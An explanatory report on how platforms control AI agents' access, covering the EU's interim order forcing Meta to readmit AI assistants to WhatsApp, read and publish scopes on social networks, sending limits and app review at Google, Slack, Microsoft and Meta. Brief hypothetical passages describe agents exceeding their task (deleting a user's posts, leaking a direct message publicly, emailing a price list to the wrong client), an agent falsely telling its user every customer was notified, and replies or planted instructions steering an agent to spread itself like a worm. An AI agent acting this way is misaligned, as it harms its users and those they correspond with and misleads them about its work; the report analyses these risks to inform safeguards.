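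In February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections, a formal document setting out its case, and warned that it might impose interim measures. On 4 March, Meta changed its policy to readmit general-purpose assistants for a fee. According to Sarram, whose company sells WhatsApp agents to businesses, Meta offered this in Europe for 12 months and charged roughly 6 to 15 US cents per message, depending on the country. Meta charged three times for an answer split into three messages.

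At those rates, a user who received 100 messages in a month would have cost the provider between $6 and $15. A company might recover that from subscribers, but would struggle to recover it from free users. The Commission thought the fee had the same effect as the earlier ban, and in April it told Meta that it intended to order access restored.

### The Commission's order

The order of 9 June 2026 gave Meta five working days to readmit general-purpose assistants on the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation or, Ribera added, until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of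 its average daily turnover.

To impose interim measures, the Commission must show that a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and that waiting risks serious and irreparable harm. It found that Meta had apparently dominated the market for consumer communication apps in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) since at least January 2023. Meta appeared to have abused that position by refusing access to a service it had previously opened to others. The Commission considered the matter urgent because users might settle on Meta AI before a full investigation was finished. It has rarely used this power, and the previous case was against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

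The Commission published the text of the decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises three arguments that Meta made and the Commission rejected: that assistants didn't need access to WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored meaningful access.

Meta's best argument is probably that AI assistants don't need WhatsApp, since anyone can use ChatGPT through its own app or website. The Commission argues that WhatsApp is a key way to reach people in Europe and that smaller companies would suffer most from losing it. The law firm Steptoe notes that Meta's earlier decision to open the API also matters, because a regulator can establish abuse more easily when a dominant company withdraws access than when it refuses access from the start. A refusal from the start is generally unlawful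 only if competitors can't do without the access. Even so, Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether WhatsApp is necessary for assistants or merely attractive.

On the technical pressures, Ribera said Meta had given no convincing justification. She added that the order required no new engineering, because Meta only had to go back to what it did until January. That is a good answer to any claim that Meta can't carry the assistants' traffic, but it doesn't show that carrying it for free costs Meta little.

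According to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026), Meta also complained publicly that the order was unfair because it let OpenAI and other very large firms use a paid product for free. The company called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay". Ribera had stressed that the order would also help small European companies, though she noted that half of the complainants were American AI companies.

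Meta's complaint has become stronger since June, when it charged businesses for other kinds of message but not for ordinary replies inside the 24-hour window. On 1 October it resumed charging other businesses for those replies, but under the order AI assistants in the EEA still send them for free. A French hotel now pays to answer a guest on WhatsApp, while OpenAI pays nothing to answer a ChatGPT user in France. Although Meta created this difference by changing its own prices, the order now leaves AI companies better off than the ordinary businesses for which Meta built the API.

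Meta appears to have complied, though Steptoe wrote after the five-day deadline that nobody had yet publicly confirmed whether access was back. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, updated on 15 October, lets assistants reply to users in EEA countries without charge. It gives 13 May as the start of free access, nearly four weeks before the order, although Ribera still described the fee as an obstacle on 9 June. Meta may have dropped the fee while the Commission was preparing its decision, or waived past charges afterwards.

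Meta said in June that it would appeal, which it can do at the EU's General Court. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a filing. An earlier case gives Meta some reason for hope. The Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, but the court suspended them within months because it seriously doubted the Commission's legal reasoning, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

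Meta still bans general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, except where the law compels it to admit them. Whether an assistant such as ChatGPT may reply to a user depends on the country code of the user's phone number. Meta has let assistants reply to users in Türkiye for free since 15 October 2026, and it charges them to reply to users in Brazil. The ban still applies in the United States and Britain.

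The case shows that a platform can use its contract to decide which kinds of sender to allow, and that competition law can override that decision only under fairly narrow conditions. The Commission relied on a rule that applies only to dominant companies, so a small messaging service could probably adopt Meta's clause without much risk. A dominant company that had never opened its API to assistants would also be harder to challenge than Meta was. Large platforms may therefore have a reason to be cautious about opening new APIs to AI agents, since closing them again could be difficult.

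Steptoe doubts that any specific obligation in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's newer law for large platforms, fits this case. The Act's messaging rule requires services like WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, but does not require them to admit AI assistants to a business API.

The order also leaves WhatsApp's other sending rules in place. If a user in France asks ChatGPT on WhatsApp to remind her of something in three days, ChatGPT will need an approved template to send the reminder unless she writes again in the meantime. If she asks it to tell her sister that lunch has moved, it can't use the API to send the message from the user's account. It could message the sister from its own number only if the sister had agreed to hear from it.

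## How do social platforms separate reading from posting?

WhatsApp's API doesn't let an assistant write as an ordinary user, but most social platforms have an API that lets software post under a user's name. Nearly all of these platforms have separate scopes for reading and publishing, though on X and Facebook an application can't publish without some permission to read. TikTok has a permission that lets an application create drafts but not publish them, and Gmail has no equivalent. Reddit's scopes will soon matter very little because the company is closing its public API.

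The table gives the permission names in use as of early December 2026. Reddit's come from *Working with Refresh Tokens*, in the documentation for PRAW, a library many developers use to access Reddit's API. Mastodon's come from its own *OAuth Scopes*, last updated in December 2022, and Bluesky's direct-message scope comes from an older guide to its protocol.

| Platform | Reading posts | Publishing | Direct messages | Can an application publish without reading? |
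|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | tweet.read | tweet.write | dm.read to read, dm.write to send | No |
| Facebook (Pages) | pages_read_engagement | pages_manage_posts | pages_messaging for both | No |
| Instagram (professional accounts) | instagram_business_basic | instagram_business_content_publish | instagram_business_manage_messages for both | Probably not |
| LinkedIn (personal profiles) | No scope open to all developers | w_member_social | No scope open to all developers | Yes |
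| TikTok | video.list | video.publish, or video.upload for drafts | Export only (portability.directmessages.single and .ongoing) | Yes |
| Reddit | read | submit | privatemessages for both | Yes |
| Bluesky | "rpc" permissions for particular API calls | app.bsky.authCreatePosts | transition:chat.bsky for both | Yes |
| Mastodon | read:statuses | write:statuses | Same scopes as posts | Yes |

### What comes with permission to post

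X's *OAuth 2.0 Authorization Code Flow with PKCE* defines the tweet.write scope as permission to post and repost. But publishing a post through the API also requires tweet.read and users.read, according to X's list of the scopes each call needs. The tweet.read scope covers every post the user can view, including those from protected accounts, which only approved followers can see. If a café owner connects a tool that posts the day's menu, she also lets it read the protected posts her friends share with her, and they have no say in this.

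An agent is riskier here than a menu tool because it may act on what it reads. X's scopes don't let an agent post without also letting it read strangers' posts, so only the developer's software can keep those posts away from it.

Facebook also requires applications that publish to have some read access, but that access is narrower. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), in a guide for the social media software company bundle.social, explains that an application requesting pages_manage_posts must also request pages_read_engagement and pages_show_list. According to Meta, pages_read_engagement covers what the Page has posted and some data about its followers. Reading visitors' comments requires another permission, pages_read_user_content, which despite its name also lets an application delete them. A business can therefore let an agent post to its Page without letting it read what visitors write there. Live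 video is an exception because it requires pages_read_user_content, according to Meta's *Features Reference*.

LinkedIn, by contrast, restricts reading more than posting. Every developer can use w_member_social, which allows an application to post, comment and like on a member's behalf, but none of the permissions open to every developer covers reading posts. In a second guide, Czuryszkiewicz (2026) says that some reading permissions need LinkedIn's approval. For company pages, LinkedIn's *Increasing Access* lists a reading scope and a posting scope, both available only after approval. Any developer can therefore build an agent that comments under a member's name, though the agent may have no permission to read the discussion it joins. Google and Microsoft also restrict reading more than sending, but LinkedIn goes further than either.

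Some platforms separate posts from replies. Facebook has one permission for a Page's posts and another, pages_manage_engagement, for its comments, and Meta's Threads has a similar division. This is useful because a business might trust an AI agent to announce a sale but not to reply to customers. On X and LinkedIn, a single scope covers both posts and replies.

Permission to publish can also include permission to delete. On X, an application with the scopes for posting can delete the user's earlier posts, and Facebook's pages_manage_posts permission lets an application edit and delete a Page's posts. An agent authorized to post one announcement could therefore delete years of the user's posts by mistake. TikTok puts editing and deleting in a separate scope, video.manage, which covers every post in the account, including those made in other applications. Users have 30 days to restore a deleted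 post.

### Posts without chosen recipients

Someone who approves an email can check the address as well as the text, but a public post has no address. It may reach the user's followers, her employer or a journalist, and any of them can copy it before she deletes it. A scope that let an agent email only colleagues would limit the harm it could do, but such a scope has no obvious counterpart for public posts. A platform could instead limit the audience, for example to the user's followers, but none of the direct-publishing scopes in the table does this.

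Anyone can also reply to a public post, so an attacker can steer an agent that reads replies to its user's posts just by replying, whereas he would need her address to steer one that reads her mail. An agent that can read private messages and post publicly can reveal private material to everyone at once. For example, an agent with the dm.read and tweet.write permissions might answer a follower's public question by quoting a direct message.

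Mastodon makes this kind of mistake easier because it treats a direct message as a post that only the people mentioned in it can see. The write:statuses scope covers both direct messages and public posts. Each post's visibility setting determines who can read it, so an agent that picks the wrong setting publishes a private message.

### Drafts and direct publishing on TikTok

TikTok has separate scopes for uploading drafts and publishing videos. With video.upload, an application can place a draft in a user's account, which the user then edits and posts in TikTok. With video.publish, the application can post directly to the user's profile. An agent with only video.upload can't publish through the API, whatever instructions it follows.

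This permission is narrower than Outlook's draft permission because it doesn't include access to what is already in the account. According to TikTok's *Manage User Access Tokens*, updated in August 2026, users may also grant only some of the scopes an application requests. A user could therefore allow drafts and refuse direct publishing, although the application might not work well if its developer hadn't planned for that.

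To publish directly, an application needs TikTok's approval for the video.publish permission and the user's consent. Until the application also passes an audit, only the account's owner can see what it posts. Under TikTok's developer guidelines, no more than five users can post through an unaudited application in 24 hours, and their accounts must be private when they post. To make a post public later, the owner has to make the account public and then change the post's privacy setting.

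This arrangement is meant for testing, and few people would want to keep their account private just to use an agent. But it shows that a platform can limit who sees an application's posts. A scope that allowed only private posts, without the other restrictions, would let a user review an agent's finished post before anyone else could see it.

An audited application can publish to everyone, but TikTok expects the user to take part each time. The application must show her a preview and the account name, and let her edit any text it has filled in. She must choose who can see the post from a menu with no default option, and the application may send the material to TikTok only after she expressly agrees. An agent that published videos while its user slept would break these rules, even if she had granted video.publish and told it to go ahead. However, these steps happen in the developer's application,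 so TikTok presumably can't tell from an API call whether a person or an agent chose who can see the post.

TikTok also rejects tools that upload only to accounts the developer or her team manages, because it wants applications to serve a wide audience. A developer who writes an agent for her own account therefore can't expect it to pass the audit.

### Instagram's professional accounts

An Instagram application doesn't need review if it serves only accounts that its developer owns or manages, according to Meta's *Instagram Platform overview*, updated on 29 October 2026. This makes an agent for the developer's own account the easiest kind to set up. The account must be professional, meaning it represents a business or a creator, so someone with an ordinary account can't use the API to let an agent post for her. Facebook is similar, since Meta offers permissions for posting to Pages, but its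 only permission for publishing to a personal timeline covers live video.

An application that serves other people's Instagram accounts needs Meta's review. If the reviewers can't test it, for example because it has no user interface, its developer may request only two permissions, instagram_basic and instagram_manage_comments. The first lets the application read the account's profile and media, and the second lets it create and delete comments. Meta therefore won't approve photo publishing for an agent that runs entirely in the background, but may allow it to comment publicly on photos. This is a considerable gap if Meta wants to keep untested software from addressing the public.

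Instagram's rule for direct messages is similar to WhatsApp's. An application can reply to someone who has contacted the account, usually for 24 hours, or for up to seven days if the person started the conversation from certain ads. A human at the business can also reply for up to seven days if the message carries a "human agent" tag. The application adds this tag, so Meta appears to rely on the developer not to add it to messages that an AI wrote.

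### Bluesky and Mastodon

Each platform above has one company that defines the scopes and controls API access. Bluesky and Mastodon divide this control among many parties. Bluesky uses the AT Protocol, an open standard that lets different organisations host users' accounts, and Mastodon is software that anyone can use to run a server.

A developer who wants access to Bluesky accounts puts a file describing the application on the web. According to AT Protocol, the file's web address serves as the application's identity, and the user's server shows the user that address and the permissions requested. No company has to approve the application first, so someone could write an agent and ask people for permission to post as them on the same day. Protection against misuse therefore depends heavily on whether people read the consent screen.

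Users can consent to more precise permissions than on the other platforms. Each account has a public repository of records such as posts and likes, and a "repo" permission lets an application write to it. Under the protocol's specification, developers can limit this permission by type of record and by action. An agent can therefore be allowed to create posts but not to delete them, an option X and Facebook don't offer.

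Long lists of such permissions are hard to read, so Bluesky groups them into permission sets with plain titles. The set app.bsky.authCreatePosts suits an application that only posts, while app.bsky.authFullApp covers posts, settings and subscriptions. AT Protocol's *Scope Builder* has recommended permission sets since they were introduced in late 2025.

On Bluesky, the publisher of a permission set can add permissions to it after a user has approved it, as long as they belong to the same family of records and API calls. Applications can receive the new permissions when they renew their tokens, without asking the user again. An application may therefore gain a permission that wasn't in the set the user approved, whereas when Google added sending to its Gmail tools for agents, users had at least approved a scope that covered it.

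Under the older AT Protocol guide, an application that wanted access to direct messages had to request transition:chat.bsky together with transition:generic, a broad scope that covers most of the account. The newer permissions can cover individual API calls, so an application could presumably request permission to send messages but not to read them.

Each Mastodon server checks an application's scopes. According to Mastodon, scopes are hierarchical, so an application with "write" also has write:statuses and every other writing scope, including those for following and blocking people. An application that doesn't specify a scope gets "read" by default, which lets it read the user's direct messages but not post.

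A narrow scope may not work on every server. In an old Pleroma bug report, *OAuth specific scopes returning 403*, a developer's application requested only write:statuses because it only needed to post text. This worked with Mastodon, but Pleroma, another server program, rejected the posts unless the application had the broader "write" scope. A developer who wants an application to work on every server may request broader permissions than it needs.

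### Labels for automated accounts

People who read a public post can't see whether its author typed it or an application sent it through the API. In a March 2026 post headed "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an "App" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, according to PPC Land (2026). Reddit also said it would keep removing spam bots and would ask some accounts to verify that a human runs them.

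Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) reports that the labels were due to appear on account profiles from 31 March. Developers can register apps built on Reddit's Developer Platform and other automated accounts that follow the rules.

The label suits an account that software runs all the time, such as one that posts football scores, but not an account whose owner writes some comments herself and leaves others to an assistant. Her own comments look automated if the account has the label, and the assistant's comments look like hers if it doesn't. A platform could avoid this problem by labeling individual posts instead. It could do this automatically for posts that arrive through its API, because the token shows which application sent each one.

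Meta's disclosure rules for Instagram chats require automated accounts to tell people that they are dealing with software, but only where the law requires it. The notice must appear at the start of the conversation, after a long gap, and when software takes over from a human. Meta draws particular attention to users in California and Germany. Where no law requires disclosure, Meta only recommends it, so a customer might message a shop's agent without learning that no person was involved.

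### When the right scope isn't enough

An application can hold the right scope and still be unable to post, because the platform charges too much or closes its API. Twitter (now X) started charging for API access in early 2023, and Fortune (2023) reported monthly fees in the tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. Elon Musk, its owner, said the company had to charge to stop automated spam, but the fees also affected accounts that posted automatic warnings of extreme weather. A high price is a poor way to separate spam from these warnings, because a spammer who makes money from posting may be able to pay it, while a volunteer who runs a weather account probably can't.

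Reddit followed in July 2023 by charging applications that used its API heavily. Huffman cited the millions of dollars Reddit spent supporting them, according to another Fortune article from 2023. The developer of Apollo, an alternative app for using Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. Apollo and a similar app, RiF, shut down on 1 July, although their users had given them all the permissions they needed. *Reddit Rehab*, by Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues, compares those users' behaviour before and after that date. Because Reddit charged by usage, the same prices would have mattered much less to an agent that posted a few times a day for one person.

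In November 2025 Reddit stopped letting developers create their own API credentials, and its *Responsible Builder Policy* now requires explicit approval before any use of the API. Postpone, a service for scheduling posts, then ended automatic posting to Reddit from 1 December. It told users they could still write and schedule Reddit posts, but would get a notification at the chosen time and publish the post themselves in Reddit's app, which it said takes about 20 seconds. The restriction thus had much the same result as TikTok's draft scope, in that software prepares the post and a person publishes it.

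Even approved applications will soon lose access to Reddit's public API. According to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes*, Reddit will stop accepting new requests to use it on 31 October 2026. Reddit's announcement, quoted in Heer's *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (2026), says that on 12 January 2027 it will begin removing access for applications that haven't registered or been in touch. All remaining public access ends in March.

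*Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026) reports that developers can move their applications to Reddit's Developer Platform and had registered 14,000 of them by early October. Reddit has set up a $1 million programme to help with the move, according to The Next Web (2026). Shared equally, that would be about $70 per registered application.

Reddit says it wants to reduce automated abuse and scraping (copying content in bulk). Scraping is a form of reading, and it was also one of Reddit's reasons for ending its RSS feeds, which let software follow new posts, on 13 November. According to older PRAW documentation, developers can combine Reddit's scopes freely, so Reddit could in principle have withdrawn "read" and kept "submit". It is closing both, perhaps because it considers automated posting a separate problem. An agent that only posts will therefore lose access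 to the public API too, although it could still try to post through the website.

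## How much may an approved application send, and who checks it first?

An application with permission to send can usually send far more than its user would. Gmail lets it send 2,000 messages a day from one company account, and Slack lets it post about 86,400 a day in a single channel. Before a developer can offer an application widely, Google and Slack check what data it requests and how the developer handles that data, while Microsoft mainly checks who the developer is. Reviewers can test an AI agent, but they can't know what it will write after they approve it.

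### What the services count

Rate limits cap how many requests or messages an application may send in a given time, but services count different things. Slack's *Rate limits* describes a separate allowance for each combination of method (a type of API call), workspace and application. If twenty colleagues use the same assistant, they share one allowance for reading channel history, while a second assistant has its own. Gmail counts usage per user and per project (usually one application). Exchange Online counts the recipients of messages sent from each mailbox and across the organisation. WhatsApp counts the people a business contacts.

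An application that exceeds a limit usually gets an error. Slack's server returns code 429, "Too Many Requests", with the number of seconds to wait, which is 30 in Slack's example. The application can still call other methods while it waits. Gmail uses codes 403 and 429, and Google advises developers to retry after increasingly long pauses. These errors mostly delay messages, because well-written software will try again, even if the message is one the agent should not have sent.

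According to Google's *Resolve errors*, the Gmail API may also take several minutes to start refusing messages after a user exceeds the daily cap, and a success code doesn't prove that a message was sent. An agent that relies on the code could tell its user it has notified every customer when some never got the message.

The table shows the most that one application could send and read in 24 hours, calculated from the companies' published limits.

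| Service | Sending limit | Most it could send | Most it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail (paid company account) | 2,000 messages a day per user | 2,000 messages | 432,000 messages per user |
| Exchange Online | 10,000 recipients a day per mailbox | 10,000 messages with one recipient each | 1.44 million requests per mailbox |
| Slack, a company's own application | About one message a second per channel | 86,400 messages per channel | At least 72 million messages |
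| Slack, a commercial application outside its Marketplace | About one message a second per channel | 86,400 messages per channel | 21,600 messages |
| WhatsApp, a new business | 250 people a day outside open 24-hour windows | Messages to 250 people, plus replies in open windows | Whatever people send it |

### Daily caps on email

Google limits an application to 6,000 Gmail API quota units per user per minute. Sending a message uses 100 units, reading one uses 20 and creating a draft uses 10, so an application can send 60 messages a minute for each user or read 300. Sending uses more units, although Google classifies reading as the more serious permission. The units measure the load on Gmail, so they don't show that Google considers sending riskier.

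An application sending 60 messages a minute would reach the daily cap of 2,000 in about 33 minutes. Google applies this cap over a rolling 24 hours and also limits a user to 10,000 recipients a day. At most 3,000 of those recipients may be outside the user's organisation, and these may include at most 2,000 different people. Since one message sent through the API can have 500 recipients, an agent could reach 2,000 people outside the organisation with four messages.

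These caps cover everything the user sends, whether through the API, Gmail's website or another mail program. If an agent uses up the day's allowance, the user can't send mail by hand either for up to 24 hours. Google won't raise the per-user limits for any reason, but it suggests that developers split the work across several Gmail accounts. Each account has its own allowance, so a company can send more by running agents in more mailboxes.

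Google introduced the current API quotas in May 2026 as part of a model for "agent tools and APIs". It said it wanted to protect against API abuse and the unintended removal of large amounts of data. Projects already using the API could keep their old quotas for at least 60 days. Google also plans to charge for use above 80 million units a day. That many units is enough for one application to send 800,000 messages across all its users.

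A developer can set a lower quota for her own project. But the same units cover both reading and sending, so she probably couldn't use it to let an agent read freely and send only five messages a day.

Microsoft's *Exchange Online limits* lists a limit of 10,000 recipients a day and 30 messages a minute for each mailbox. Exchange Online normally holds messages that exceed the per-minute limit and sends them over the following minutes. A single message can have up to 1,000 recipients, so ten messages would use up the daily allowance. Administrators can lower the maximum number of recipients per message to as few as one. This would stop an agent from sending a single email to many people, though it could still write to them one at a time.

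A mailing list in the organisation's address book counts as one recipient, however many people are on it. An agent could therefore write to a list of 4,900 colleagues and use only one of the 10,000 recipients it is allowed. Lists with 5,000 or more members must either accept messages only from named people or have a moderator approve each message.

For mail to outsiders, Microsoft has added a cap for the whole organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing Exchange Online Tenant Outbound Email Limits* (2025) gives the formula, in which *n* is the number of paid email licences:

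daily external recipients = 500 × *n*^0.7 + 9,500

An organisation with 100 licences can reach 22,059 external recipients a day, after which messages to outsiders bounce. The mailbox limit alone, 10,000 recipients a day, would let its 100 users reach a million. Two malfunctioning agents that each reached 10,000 outsiders would leave 2,059 for everyone else, so one team's agents could stop another team from answering its customers.

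Microsoft is also tightening the cap for new organisations. According to *Updates to Tenant External Recipient Rate Limit (TERRL) Quotas* (2026), a new organisation gets 10% of its normal quota in roughly its first month and 25% in its second. Organisations with only trial licences get 500 recipients a day instead of 5,000. Microsoft planned to finish this change by the end of November 2026. The change makes sense against spammers, who can open new accounts when they lose old ones, but it does not further limit an agent in an established company.

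Microsoft had also planned to cap the number of external recipients for each mailbox, which would have restricted single agents more. It dropped the plan in January 2026 because customers said the cap would cause them serious operational problems, according to Microsoft's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Some of those customers presumably run ordinary business software that sends a lot of mail, such as invoices, and a limit low enough to restrain an agent would also have blocked that mail.

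### Slack's tighter limit on reading

Slack allows short bursts but otherwise limits posting to about one message a second per channel. A further limit for the whole workspace would stop an application from posting at that rate in every channel at once.

Slack used to let applications make at least 50 requests a minute for channel history. On 29 May 2025 it cut this to one request a minute, returning at most 15 messages, for commercial applications that it hasn't approved for its Marketplace, according to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps*. Such an application can read at most 21,600 channel messages a day (15 × 1,440) from an entire workspace, but it can post four times as many in a single channel. Reading thread replies has a separate limit of the same size.

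The new limit makes some ordinary tasks impractical for an assistant. If a user returns from holiday to 300 new messages in a channel, an assistant under this limit needs about 20 minutes to fetch them, or longer if her colleagues are also using the assistant. Her employer's own application could fetch them in one request.

The limit applies to applications created after that date and to new installations of older ones. Slack's current notice still exempts existing installations, although some guides wrongly report that Slack extended the limit to them in March 2026. Slack also exempts applications that a company builds for its own use, and repeated this in *Clarifying rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps*. These applications can still make at least 50 requests a minute for up to 1,000 messages each, enough for up to 72 million messages a day.

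How much an agent may read therefore depends on who built it and how they distribute it. Two agents with the same model and instructions could have limits that differ by a factor of more than 3,000. An AI company can't avoid the lower limit by having each customer set up a "custom" application from a template, because Slack's terms treat that as commercial distribution too.

Slack said it made the change because unvetted applications could copy large amounts of sensitive conversation, a risk it linked to more powerful AI. It wants developers to switch to its Real-time Search API, which lets an application look up messages as needed without storing them. This is a reasonable answer to bulk copying, and it also gives Slack more control over which AI companies can build products on its customers' messages. But Slack did not change the limits on posting, so an unreviewed agent can send as fast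 as a reviewed one.

### WhatsApp's volume tiers

WhatsApp limits how many different people a business may message in a rolling 24 hours outside open customer service windows. Meta's *Messaging Limits* lists five levels: 250, 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and unlimited. A business has to qualify to move to a higher level.

A new business starts with a limit of 250. It can qualify for 2,000 by verifying its identity with Meta, directly or through a partner company. It can also qualify by delivering 2,000 messages to different people within 30 days, using templates with a high quality rating. Meta then examines the quality of its messages before raising the limit. After that, the limit rises one level within six hours whenever the business is sending high-quality messages and has used at least half its current limit in the past week.

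*Messaging Limits for WhatsApp*, a guide from the marketing software company Insider One, adds that Meta looks at how often a business sends messages, how customers respond and whether the business follows WhatsApp's policies. Bad messages can lower the rating only after people have received them.

These levels suit agents better than a fixed cap does, because a hotel that is new to the platform can't have an agent write to 10,000 former guests on the first day. However, the limit belongs to the business, so a new agent at an established hotel chain inherits whatever limit the chain's earlier messages earned. According to Meta's *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, all of a business's phone numbers have shared one limit since October 2025. This stops a business from getting around the limit by adding numbers, but a marketing agent could now use up the whole allowance and block the chain's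 booking reminders.

### Rules for bulk email

Mail providers also restrict what they accept from outside. Since February 2024, Google's sender guidelines have set extra rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF, which lists the servers that may send mail for a domain; DKIM, which adds a digital signature; and DMARC, which checks that these match the address the recipient sees and specifies what the recipient's provider should do if they don't. Marketing messages must include a one-click way to unsubscribe. Senders must also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%, and Google recommends staying below 0.1%.

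Authentication helps to show that a message came from the domain it names, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it. When an assistant sends through its user's Gmail account, Google's servers send the message, so it normally passes the same checks as one the user typed.

The complaint rule depends on the share of recipients who complain, so it can miss a single harmful message among many. A sender of 5,000 messages reaches 0.3% when 15 people complain. If an agent sends one of those recipients something seriously harmful and only that person complains, the rate is 0.02%.

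### How Google checks an application

Google's review concentrates on an application's identity, its reasons for wanting data and its security. Google's *Restricted scope verification* describes the process for restricted scopes, such as those for reading Gmail:

1. The developer declares every scope that the application requests.
2. Google checks the application's name, its website, its privacy policy and the developer's ownership of the web domain. This usually takes two to three business days.
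3. The developer explains how the application uses each restricted scope and why a narrower one wouldn't do.
4. The developer submits a video that shows a user giving consent and the application using each scope. A tool that automates tasks must also show how users create their automations and where their data goes.
5. Google checks that the application is of a type it allows to use the scope.
6. If the application can access restricted data through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google examines its security. The developer must repeat this at least every 12 months.

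For sensitive scopes such as gmail.send, Google's *Sensitive scope verification* also requires a justification and a video, but not the security assessment. In 2024, Google expected reviews of sensitive scopes to take ten days. Reviews of restricted scopes can take several weeks. The developer of an application called Hala AI complained in *OAuth Verification Status Request*, a post on Google's developer forum, that a review for a calendar scope had lasted 52 days.

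The assessment checks that the developer can store users' data securely and delete it on request, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. Khalil, writing for the security company DeepStrike, describes two levels of assessment as of November 2026. At the lower level, the developer runs the tests and a laboratory reviews the results, while at the higher level, the laboratory runs the tests. Google decides which level an application needs.

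Good security also protects against unwanted sending. The developer of a popular assistant may hold tokens for thousands of mailboxes, and anyone who stole them could send email as any of the assistant's users. An application that has only gmail.send carries the same risk, but Google exempts it from the security assessment.

Google's reviewers can also ask a developer to use narrower scopes. The developer must then agree or explain why the application can't work with them. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* recommends gmail.send to developers who requested gmail.compose but don't need to manage drafts. Reviewers reject programs that only send mail but request full mailbox access to use the older SMTP protocol. These programs must switch to the Gmail API and gmail.send.

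This advice reduces how much mail an application can see, but it gives developers another reason to build agents that send directly instead of leaving drafts for the user.

Many agents never go through this process. Google doesn't require verification for an application used only by its developer and a few people she knows, or for one an organisation builds for its own staff. Someone who writes an agent for her own mailbox can click past Google's warning that the application is unverified and give it full access to her mail. In a company, an administrator may still have to approve the agent.

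### Slack's review, and its special rules for AI

Slack installs and tests the applications it lists in its Marketplace. According to Slack, a developer must first have the application running in at least ten active workspaces. After automated tests, reviewers take up to ten business days to check the application's description, documents and reasons for requesting each scope. They then test how it works, which can take another ten weeks.

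Slack's *FAQ* (2025) says that reviewers also test whether an application encrypts its connections and verifies that incoming requests come from Slack. They don't read its code, and Slack calls the process a "moment-in-time review". Developers themselves certify that their statements about security and data handling are true. Slack may also carry out a deeper security review, including manual tests for vulnerabilities and misuse, but warns that passing it doesn't prove an application is secure.

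Once Slack approves an application, its developer can't change its scopes or other settings on Slack without another review, so the developer of an agent approved only for reading can't add permission to post without Slack's knowledge. Slack also audits listed applications regularly. But the language model and its instructions usually run on the developer's servers, and Slack doesn't inspect the code, so it has no direct way to see that the model has changed. Slack requires a new review for substantial changes in what an application does, but a developer may not think of a new model as such a change.

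Slack's *Submission guidelines and requirements* includes rules for AI applications. Developers must name the model, state how long users' data is kept and warn people that the model's answers may be wrong. The application must not take unexpected actions, such as joining every public channel. It also must not make decisions with legal, medical or similarly serious effects without human review. An agent that approved or refused requests for workplace adjustments on its own would break this last rule.

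These rules address the risks of an agent that acts on its own more directly than Google's do. Slack also has general rules against spamming people, impersonating them or surprising them by having an application post in a channel. A reviewer can check how an application asks for approval and reject one whose design plainly allows such surprises. It is much harder to test whether the agent will avoid unexpected actions in every later conversation, because the model may respond differently to a message the reviewer never tried.

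Slack carries out an "enhanced review" of AI applications that request particularly powerful scopes, including those for searching, reading message history and files, and inviting people to conversations. Chat:write, the scope for posting messages, isn't on the list, so an agent that can only post gets the ordinary review. Slack says it wants to reduce the risk of unexpected behaviour, but an unexpected post is the kind colleagues are most likely to notice.

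### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's basic check is much lighter. According to Microsoft's *Publisher verification*, the company confirms that a developer's organisation is genuine and then shows a blue badge on the application's consent screen. Verification is free and can take minutes if the developer already has a verified partner account. Microsoft states that the badge does not indicate an application's quality, and it offers a separate certification for developers who want to show that they meet security standards.

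Publisher verification still has some effect where an organisation uses risk-based step-up consent, a setting that stops employees from approving most newer applications from unverified publishers if these ask for more than basic profile information. This makes it harder for a criminal to pose as a well-known company. But under the default policy described earlier, an employee can approve Mail.Send herself, so a verified company could get permission for its agent to send mail as her without Microsoft having tested the agent.

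Meta reviews permissions one by one. The developer explains how the application uses each permission, records it in use and gives reviewers a way to test it. Meta's Instagram rules show that this process is poorly suited to an agent that runs in the background. On WhatsApp, Meta's contract excludes general-purpose assistants in most countries, so passing a review wouldn't help them.

### One damaging message

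Suppose a user's assistant emails a confidential price list to the wrong client. Sending the message uses 100 of the 6,000 quota units available that minute, and it counts as one of the 2,000 messages allowed that day. It passes authentication because it came from her account, and the client has little reason to report it as spam. The assistant's developer may have passed Google's review with a video in which the assistant wrote to the right client. The security assessor may have confirmed, correctly, that nobody can steal the price list from the developer's servers.

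The controls in this example guard against data theft and mass sending, and the message passes them all. Microsoft describes its sending limits as a defence against spam and mass-mailing worms, and Slack's 2025 change was explicitly about bulk copying. It would be unfair to call these controls failures for letting through a message they weren't designed to stop.

The daily caps could still limit the damage in some cases. If a planted instruction made an agent forward that instruction to everyone in the user's address book, it would spread much like an email worm, and the caps would slow it down. But 2,000 messages a day would still let it reach many people, and each recipient's agent would have its own allowance.

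WhatsApp is a partial exception, because its template rule would block the price list unless the client had messaged the business in the past day.

Exchange Online offers a more direct safeguard. Administrators can create mail rules that send messages to a human moderator for approval, and they could apply such a rule to an agent's mailbox. Exchange Online would hold the price list until a moderator reviewed it. If nobody approved the message, it would expire after two to nine days. This works best if the agent has its own mailbox, since a rule for the user's mailbox would also hold up her own messages.

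## Do applications and agents ask for more permission than they need?

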